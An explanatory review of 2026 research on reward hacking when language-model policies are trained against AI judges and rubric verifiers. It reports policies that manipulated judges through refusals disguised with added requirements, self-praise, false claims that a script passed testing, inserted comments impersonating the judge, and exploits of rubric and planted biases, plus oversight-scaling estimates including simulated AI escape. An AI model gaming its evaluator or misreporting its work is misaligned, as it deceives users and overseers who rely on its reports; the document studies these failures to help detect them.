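The Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which a judge compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge, GPT-4.1, had played no part in the training. The benchmark also differed from training in its mix of requests and in comparing pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3.

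Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compare two responses. The policy wrote eight responses to each request, and each response's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, so training took about six times as long, and they used only 8-billion-parameter judges and the Llama policy. The fine-tuned judge with reasoning agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the one without reasoning. Training against the judge without reasoning again led to severe reward hacking, while the policy trained against the reasoning judge did well when the gold judge evaluated it.

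The table gives results on both parts of the benchmark. The hard prompts are mostly difficult questions about software and mathematics. Only the first two of the four score columns are adjusted for style features such as length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted | Creative writing, unadjusted | Hard prompts, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, judge that compares | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
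| Llama policy, judge that scores | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% | 67.6% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% | 16.2% |

Without the style adjustment, the policy trained against the comparing judge ranked above all 28 other models on both parts. As the judge, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's responses well above its own.

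Instead of refusing, this policy learned to answer the request but also to restate it with extra requirements that its answer happened to meet. It also repeatedly described its answer as complete and correct. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and to mark down the other response for ignoring them.

One request was for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy's script would have failed when run because it calls a screenshot function that MoviePy, the video library it uses, does not have, but the response included a claim that the script had passed a test. The benchmark's instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. GPT-4.1 wrote one that followed the invented requirements and copied the faulty script, then declared the policy's response exactly correct.

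### Which judges produced high gold scores

Liu and colleagues varied how they built the judges to find out why reasoning affected the gold scores so much. The table combines those tests with the main results for judges that score one response at a time.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell severely |
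| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, distilled medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than short, worse on average than long |
| 4B, distilled long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
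| 8B, distilled long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Static agreement did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement, at 89.7, did not reason but received a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request. Policies trained against it still hacked its scores. The 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone and the 4-billion-parameter judge that had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning led to opposite results, although both had agreement of about 86.

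Distillation therefore mattered more than reasoning alone. Policies trained against the original Qwen3 4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, quickly earned higher scores from it but showed only limited improvement in the gold judge's scores.

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Short reasoning averaged 43 tokens, medium 200 and long 982. Policies reached high proxy scores fastest against the judge with short reasoning, which also led to worse hacking than the judge with medium reasoning. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only training examples on which the gold judge gave the same verdict as it did with long reasoning. This left about 125,000 examples for the judge with short reasoning and about 165,000 for each of the others, so a smaller training set may explain part of its weakness.

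Liu and colleagues concluded that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential and that more reasoning was crucial for training stronger policies. But "stronger" here means scored higher by the gold judge, and the clearest success by that measure was a policy that refused to do its task. The ablations identify what makes training against a small judge produce policies that gpt-oss-120b scores highly, but they do not establish that the same factors lead policies to write better responses.

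It is also still unclear whether reasoning judges have a general advantage. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) later compared ways of training judges to reason or to answer directly, but it did not isolate the effect of the reasoning itself.

### When proxy and gold share a weakness

A simple decomposition explains how a policy can get worse while every measurement improves. Divide each judge's score into true quality, an error that both judges make, and an error of its own:

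proxy = quality + shared error + proxy's own error

gold = quality + shared error + gold's own error

Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score cancels true quality and the error the two judges share, leaving only the difference between their individual errors. The gap therefore contains no information about true quality or the shared error.

Suppose that an honest essay has a true quality of 6, and the proxy and gold judges both correctly score it 6. A manipulative refusal has a true quality of 1, but both judges give it a 9. As training replaces essays with refusals, the proxy and gold scores both rise from 6 to 9 and the gap between them stays at zero, while true quality falls from 6 to 1.

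This could explain why the two kinds of judge produced such different curves. A judge without reasoning may have many easily found errors that other judges don't share. A policy that exploits them loses gold score, so the hacking is visible. If a better judge has fewer of these errors, the policy must search longer, and the exploit it finds is more likely to work on other judges too. The long, slow phase before the sharp rise fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

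*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) adds a small piece of supporting evidence. Wang trained policies on grade-school mathematics against Qwen2.5 judges, then gave the wrong answers that had fooled those judges to a Llama judge. A score of 0 means these answers fooled the Llama judge no more often than ordinary wrong answers did, and 1 means they always fooled it. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for another. Those that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some from the 7-billion-parameter runs were correct answers that the checking program had misread. Exploits of the stronger judges thus seemed to transfer somewhat better.

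Distillation is another likely source of shared errors. A judge that learns to imitate the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its mistakes, such as accepting a rule because the response mentions it. This would explain why only the distilled judges led to such high gold scores. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was vulnerable too and none of the training judges had learned from it. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so their weaknesses may have a common origin.

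### Telling improvement from manipulation

People found the problem in this case by reading only about 100 responses. A sudden acceleration in the gold score is a useful signal to start reading, and Liu and colleagues took it as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. Reading works well when the trick is as conspicuous as refusing to write an essay, but less well when the responses look normal and contain a mistake that a reader would have to check to find.

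*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) documented mistakes of that kind. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics using their own verdicts on their answers, in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and cleanly organized, but contained arithmetic errors. A reader who looked only for strange wording or self-praise would have missed these errors.

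As another check, Zhou gave the same model's answers from before and after training to judges that were not used in the training, including some from other families. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for the Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters. Even a panel that accepted an answer only when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all agreed accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

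Disagreement between unrelated judges is therefore good evidence of a problem, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of quality. Unrelated judges can also wrongly reject the same answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know," using strict judges from several laboratories. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Training against a majority vote of five judges led two models to refuse 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals of former states that they had previously answered correctly.

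Zhou found that having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review was a much stronger defense. This reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the answer under review. The method needs a question with a definite answer that the judge can usually find, so it would not transfer easily to essays. GPT-4.1's copied script also shows that writing an answer first gives little protection if the response under review has already changed how the judge understands the question.

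Tasks that a program can check avoid this problem, because the wording of a response can't make the program miscount its words. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) used such checks on a Qwen2.5 7B policy trained against an existing 8-billion-parameter judge that compares responses by rubric. The policy's score on an earlier version of Arena-Hard rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but only from 53.1 to 55.6 after adjusting for style. Its average on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, fell from 77.0 to 73.8. On a second test of instruction following, its score fell from 51.7 to 39.3.

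The policy had learned to claim that it had followed the instructions, and did so explicitly in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, compared with one response from the starting model. Policies trained against Liu and Wang's own judge, which can run a program to check requirements such as word limits, made at most two such claims. These claims of compliance are a milder version of the Llama policy's self-praise, and they arose with different judges, data and researchers.

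*OPD Before RL* (2026) reported the same behavior in another policy trained with rubrics, which increasingly asserted that its responses met the criteria even when the requested explanation was missing. The researchers used keywords to find such responses and had a model regrade them, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of the drop may come from the stricter standard of evidence, which could lower the scores of honest responses too.

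Researchers can also use known answers to track a judge's decline. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an ordinary judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate as the policy learned to write incorrect answers that the judge accepted. But averages can still hide damage, as they did in Yue and Vance's experiment. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall rate of "I don't know" revealed the missing capitals, which Yue and Vance found only when they tested that kind of question separately.

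No direct replication of Liu and colleagues' experiment appears to have come out by early December 2026, but later work supports parts of it. Wang found that among non-reasoning judges in the same family, larger ones were fooled less deeply, and two other teams found that policies learned to praise their own compliance. The central result, a long rise in gold score that turned out to be manipulation, still depends on one gold judge and, in its most extreme form, on one starting policy. A useful replication would use a gold judge from a different developer than the model whose reasoning the training judges had copied, and would have people rate responses throughout training, including the first 700 steps.

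## May 2026: stronger verifiers that grade by rubric

Liu and colleagues had found that giving a rubric to a non-reasoning judge did not stop reward hacking. However, developers who train on rubrics often use a large general-purpose model as the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger verifier of this kind protects the policy from reward hacking. The stronger verifier made far fewer exploitable errors, but the policy's responses still got worse in ways that the rubrics did not cover, which applying the same rubrics more accurately could not have fixed.

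### How a rubric becomes a reward

When a verifier grades by rubric, the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that checking a response against a known answer is a special case of rubric grading in which the rubric has a single criterion.

One medical training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria, including these four:

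| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 |
| Avoids giving a single certain diagnosis | 9 |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 |
| Describes whiplash or neck muscle strain as common injuries | 7 |

Suppose these four criteria made up the whole rubric, with a total weight of 34. A response that meets all but the one about warning signs earns (8 + 9 + 7)/34, or 0.71. If the policy adds "see a doctor if anything feels wrong" and the verifier wrongly accepts this as a list of warning signs, the reward rises to 1.00, although the response is hardly better.

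### A weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5 7B policies on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, they trained one policy against GPT-4o-mini and another against gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. All other settings were the same.

As a reference, a panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward therefore came from the verifier's verdicts, not the rubrics.

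The researchers chose the two verifiers after measuring how often each of several candidates agreed with the panel's majority on the starting policy's responses. In the table, "wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the candidate marked as met but the panel's majority did not.

| Candidate verifier | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
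|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked reward hacking during training with a measure they called the exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training verifier credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject.

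In the car accident example, suppose the verifier credits only the first two criteria at one checkpoint and all four at the next. The two new credits have weights of 10 and 7. If the whole panel rejects the credit for warning signs, the exploitation rate is 10/17, or 59%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

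The rise in the rate under the weak verifier is more informative than its starting level. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about a tenth of all medical criteria. New credits probably include many borderline cases, where the verdict can change from one response to the next even if the policy has learned nothing. The rate excludes any credit that even one panel judge accepted, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

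Training against the weak verifier improved the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* used the same weak verifier with a Qwen3 8B policy and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge, and reported a steeper fall. In its science run, the gold score dropped 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

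The pattern held for larger policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but a similar share of their new credits was false. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger policy did not widen the gap between proxy and gold scores.

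### A check on an outside benchmark

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training verifier nor a panel member, graded the responses.

| Training step | Trained against GPT-4o-mini | Trained against gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
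| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

By these scores, the policy trained against the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, although the paper's text puts the loss at 25%. By the same scores, the policy trained against the strong verifier improved until step 350 and then levelled off, with no clear downturn in the range tested. Its peak gain was about a third larger. Each condition had only one training run, so the experiment cannot show how much the results would vary by chance.

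As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the training verifier's score didn't show when to stop training, since it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled responses, and compared the probabilities that the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it.

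In all four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. But the signal measures progress toward responses that fit the rubric, so it can't be used to detect faults that the rubric omits.

### What more strength would add

Stronger verification reduced the number of errors without changing their nature. Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 53,447 false credits:

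- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving two examples where the criterion required three.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the response only implied, or a claim without its required explanation.
- In 29.4%, the response covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions in each category were nearly identical and barely changed during training. The researchers concluded that the errors reflect basic limits of checking by rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. Two verifiers are weak evidence for that, especially as both come from OpenAI. The categories are also broad enough to hide differences in which criteria a policy can exploit.

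The candidates' agreement with the panel also suggests diminishing returns. In medicine, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b, but by only 0.5 from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-5. The researchers did not train a policy against GPT-5, so they could not show whether that last gain would matter under optimization.

The panel may be too imprecise to reveal further improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong verifier was thus about as accurate as the panel members, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong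 verifier's runs may have been correct.

Other experiments also suggest that, once the rubrics are fixed, a judge's size does not reliably predict how well it trains a policy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge still meaningfully affects the trained policy. In *QUBRIC* (2026), however, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained policies about as well as a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading proprietary model. The paper attributes this to the judge's task, which depends more on applying a given rubric reliably than on general capability.

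In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter judge built for rubric grading reached a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for a policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. A higher rubric score indicates better responses only to the extent that the rubric measures quality.

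### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues next compared the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b with its starting model. The three panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without them. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the responses had changed.

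| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics gave little weight to faults. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize faults, such as false statements. Useful facts are easy to list in advance, but a response can be misleading, bloated or off-topic in too many ways to list.

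During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the policy gained 13.4 points of reward from added content and lost less than 0.2 points from added faults. Even if it had violated every fault criterion it originally met, it would have lost only 4.4 points, much less than it gained from added content.

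The policy also has to answer without seeing the rubric. When the untrained model could see the medical rubrics, it scored 0.75 with the panel. Without them, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38. Much of the task is therefore guessing what a rubric will contain, and a response that covers more points is more likely to include the right ones. This fits the growth in average response length under the strong verifier, from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

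Longer responses contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. But among responses to the same prompt, the share of incorrect claims had almost no correlation with the number of content criteria met. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it wrote more.

Even a verifier that judged every criterion correctly would not solve this problem, because the formula calculates the reward only from those verdicts. Two responses that meet the same criteria earn the same reward, even if one also includes an invented drug dose that no criterion covers.

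Policies trained against the strong verifier still declined less than those trained against the weak one. In medicine, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training against the weak verifier and by 0.95 after training against the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The science policy trained against the strong verifier came closest to matching its starting model, but it won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

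However, the judges without rubrics were not neutral, because their instructions listed conciseness as one of five qualities and required them to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a response three times as long could lose points even if its error rate was the same. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they directed the judges to the faults that the policy had developed. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's responses had grown to only 1.7 times their original length, its overall rating fell by just 0.24 points.

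*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine with a Qwen3 4B policy and other judges. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the comparisons it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. However, both judges preferred the trained policies in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed sharply about science.

The same experiments suggest that adding up the criteria to compute the reward is another cause. In a weighted sum, a response can make up for a missing emergency referral with several pieces of minor advice. One test used criteria written by physicians and not used in training. Training raised the policy's score on rubrics of the kind it was optimizing from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0.

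The researchers then tried three changes to the reward, keeping the same training verifier. Grouping the criteria, so that a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it, raised the final score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9. Having the verifier read the whole list and give a single score raised it to 36.7. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised it to 34.2. None of these changes came close to restoring the starting score of 54.1.

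*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, also concludes that a better verifier does not fix a badly specified rubric. It cites a comparison in which a policy trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, while one trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9.

### Planting known biases in a judge

These experiments do not show which of a judge's errors a policy will find first, because an ordinary judge has many unknown errors at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases. Their training reward was

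reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

The ordinary score runs from 0 to 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm closing tone, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format. For each feature, the researchers trained a Qwen3 4B policy on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. They used the ordinary score as the measure of true quality.

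Policies exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. The table shows the step at which the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
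| VerInstruct | Fixed format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10% of good responses and 20% of poor ones contained it, the odds would be 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, giving a ratio of 0.44.

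Policies generally found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded tended to appear in good responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that rewarding good responses makes such a feature more common during training, so the policy receives the bonus more often. This pattern comes from only six runs and is imperfect, but it held in further tests with larger and smaller bonuses. Larger bonuses also led to earlier discovery. With a bonus for particular words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 when the bonus was 0.3 and at step 70 when it was 1.0.

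Once the policy discovered a feature, how quickly it exploited it depended on how easily it could produce it. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3 4B produced in only 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might therefore exploit such a bias faster.

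The damage also varied with the bias. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policy that exploited particular words scored 44.4 and the one that exploited a warm tone scored 43.2, so both kept only part of the improvement. The policy that learned self-praise fell to 36.1, which is 6.7 points below the starting model.

In the two remaining runs, the policy never exploited the judge's bias toward a warm tone on VerInstruct or a fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in time. The judge was biased throughout, so a run without hacking does not show that a judge has no exploitable errors. Stopping the test at step 400 would also have missed both cases of self-praise, including the one that did the most damage on HealthBench.

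## August to November 2026: judge strength on tasks with checkable answers

To assess medical advice or essays, researchers need another model as the reference for quality. Liu and colleagues' gold judge shared a weakness with the judges it was meant to check. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. Researchers can hide the answers from the judge, use only the judge's scores as the reward, and then check every response against the answers.

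In late 2026, studies using tasks with checkable answers examined whether a judge's resistance to overoptimization depends on its own ability or on its ability relative to the policy's, which earlier experiments had left open. If its own ability matters, a judge that is good enough for a task could supervise successive generations of policies. If relative ability matters, developers must improve the judge whenever they improve the policy. Most experiments cannot separate the two, because replacing a judge with a larger one while keeping the same policy raises both.

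### A model of the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modeled oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it. Each side has a skill rating for that contest, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_evader − E_overseer)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven.

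The skill ratings depend in turn on general ability, which the researchers measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses. They assumed that skill stays flat until a model is able to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game. On the straight part, an overseer of general ability g and an evader of general ability h have the ratings

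E_overseer = a + m·g and E_evader = b + n·h

The evader's advantage is therefore b − a + n·h − m·g. If the slopes m and n are equal, the outcome depends only on the gap h − g. If n is zero, only the overseer's ability matters. In this model, either account can be right, depending on how much extra ability helps each side at a given task.

The slopes differed between the four games that Engels and colleagues tested. In a debate game, where two models argued opposite sides of a question, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not. In a game where one model hid a malicious flaw in a program and another inspected it, extra ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector. Stronger attackers more often produced flaws that worked, but they did not hide them better.

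The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each approved model oversees a somewhat stronger one. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaws and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. The debate figure is only slightly above chance, because a judge that picked sides at random would be right half the time. The researchers prompted the models to play these roles but did not train any of them against an overseer, so the estimates leave out any further effect of optimization.

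### A judge weaker than its policy

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), released in August 2026, a Google DeepMind team trained a policy against a weaker judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team never updated. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favor.

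The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily during training. The reward kept rising, while the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. Among other tricks, the policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. It did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

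A further experiment suggests why one trick could spread so far. The team cut the training set to a fifth and compared rewards on training problems with rewards on held-out ones. The smaller set widened the gap between them a lot when the reward came from true answers, but only a little when it came from the judge. The researchers inferred that a judge's errors are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, so a policy that learns an exploit on a few problems can use it on many others.

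The team also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it faster. This test does not establish the paper's claim that reward hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, because the team used only one policy, and weakening the judge lowered both its own ability and its ability relative to that policy.

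The same team strengthened a fixed judge by having the policy also act as a critic. The critic read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of votes the solution lost. The table gives the highest validation accuracy under each kind of reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge helped by a trained critic | 74.7% | 4 |
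| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the true answers. Its effect after the peak matters more, since a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. Some of this stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on solving problems.

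The benefit also depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In early runs without the limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer text. The researchers think that debate training will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. This happened in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the paper discusses. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

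The judge's weakness still limited how much a critic could help. The critic invented quotations and easily swayed the weakened judge. A rebuttal from the solver corrected much of this and brought accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and a critic. In a separate test, the team trained the critic on the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but was slow to learn to convince the frozen judge.

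### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

In October 2026, Wang varied both the policy and the judge, which is necessary to separate the two accounts. He trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, against eight judges in 12 pairings. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without writing out any reasoning.

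For each pairing, Wang set an acceptance threshold that let through 80% of the policy's correct answers at the start of training. He then tracked F, the share of wrong answers above the threshold, and computed

fooled fraction = (F now − F at the start) / (1 − F at the start)

For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 47% later, so the fooled fraction is (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.37. A value of 1 would mean the judge had come to accept every wrong answer.

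The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, averaged over steps 101 to 150. Ranking accuracy, measured before training, is how often the judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The last column gives the policy's accuracy on held-out problems at step 150, which was 33% at the start.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, later | Fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy |
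|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size predicted the outcome poorly, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85. Ranking accuracy before training was a better but imperfect predictor. The OLMo 7B and Llama 8B judges had almost equal accuracy but ended 0.18 apart.

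Wang had chosen two comparisons in advance to test the relative-ability account. He measured a judge's advantage as the log odds of its ranking accuracy minus the log odds of the policy's accuracy. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, that is

log(0.844/0.156) − log(0.33/0.67) = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40

For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, which started with an accuracy of 61%, the advantage is only about 1.5. Yet the 3-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction passed 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner and ended 0.40 higher. If relative ability determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long. The second comparison was between the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with the smaller policy, an advantage of 1.76, and the 3-billion-parameter judge with the larger policy, an advantage of 0.99. Again the weaker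 judge's fooled fraction passed 0.5 first, in about half as many steps, and ended 0.32 higher.

The results are similar when the judge is held fixed. The larger policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge less deeply than the smaller policy did (0.65 compared with 0.82), even though the judge had less of an advantage over the larger policy. Both policies fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge to about the same depth. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy did not overoptimize more.

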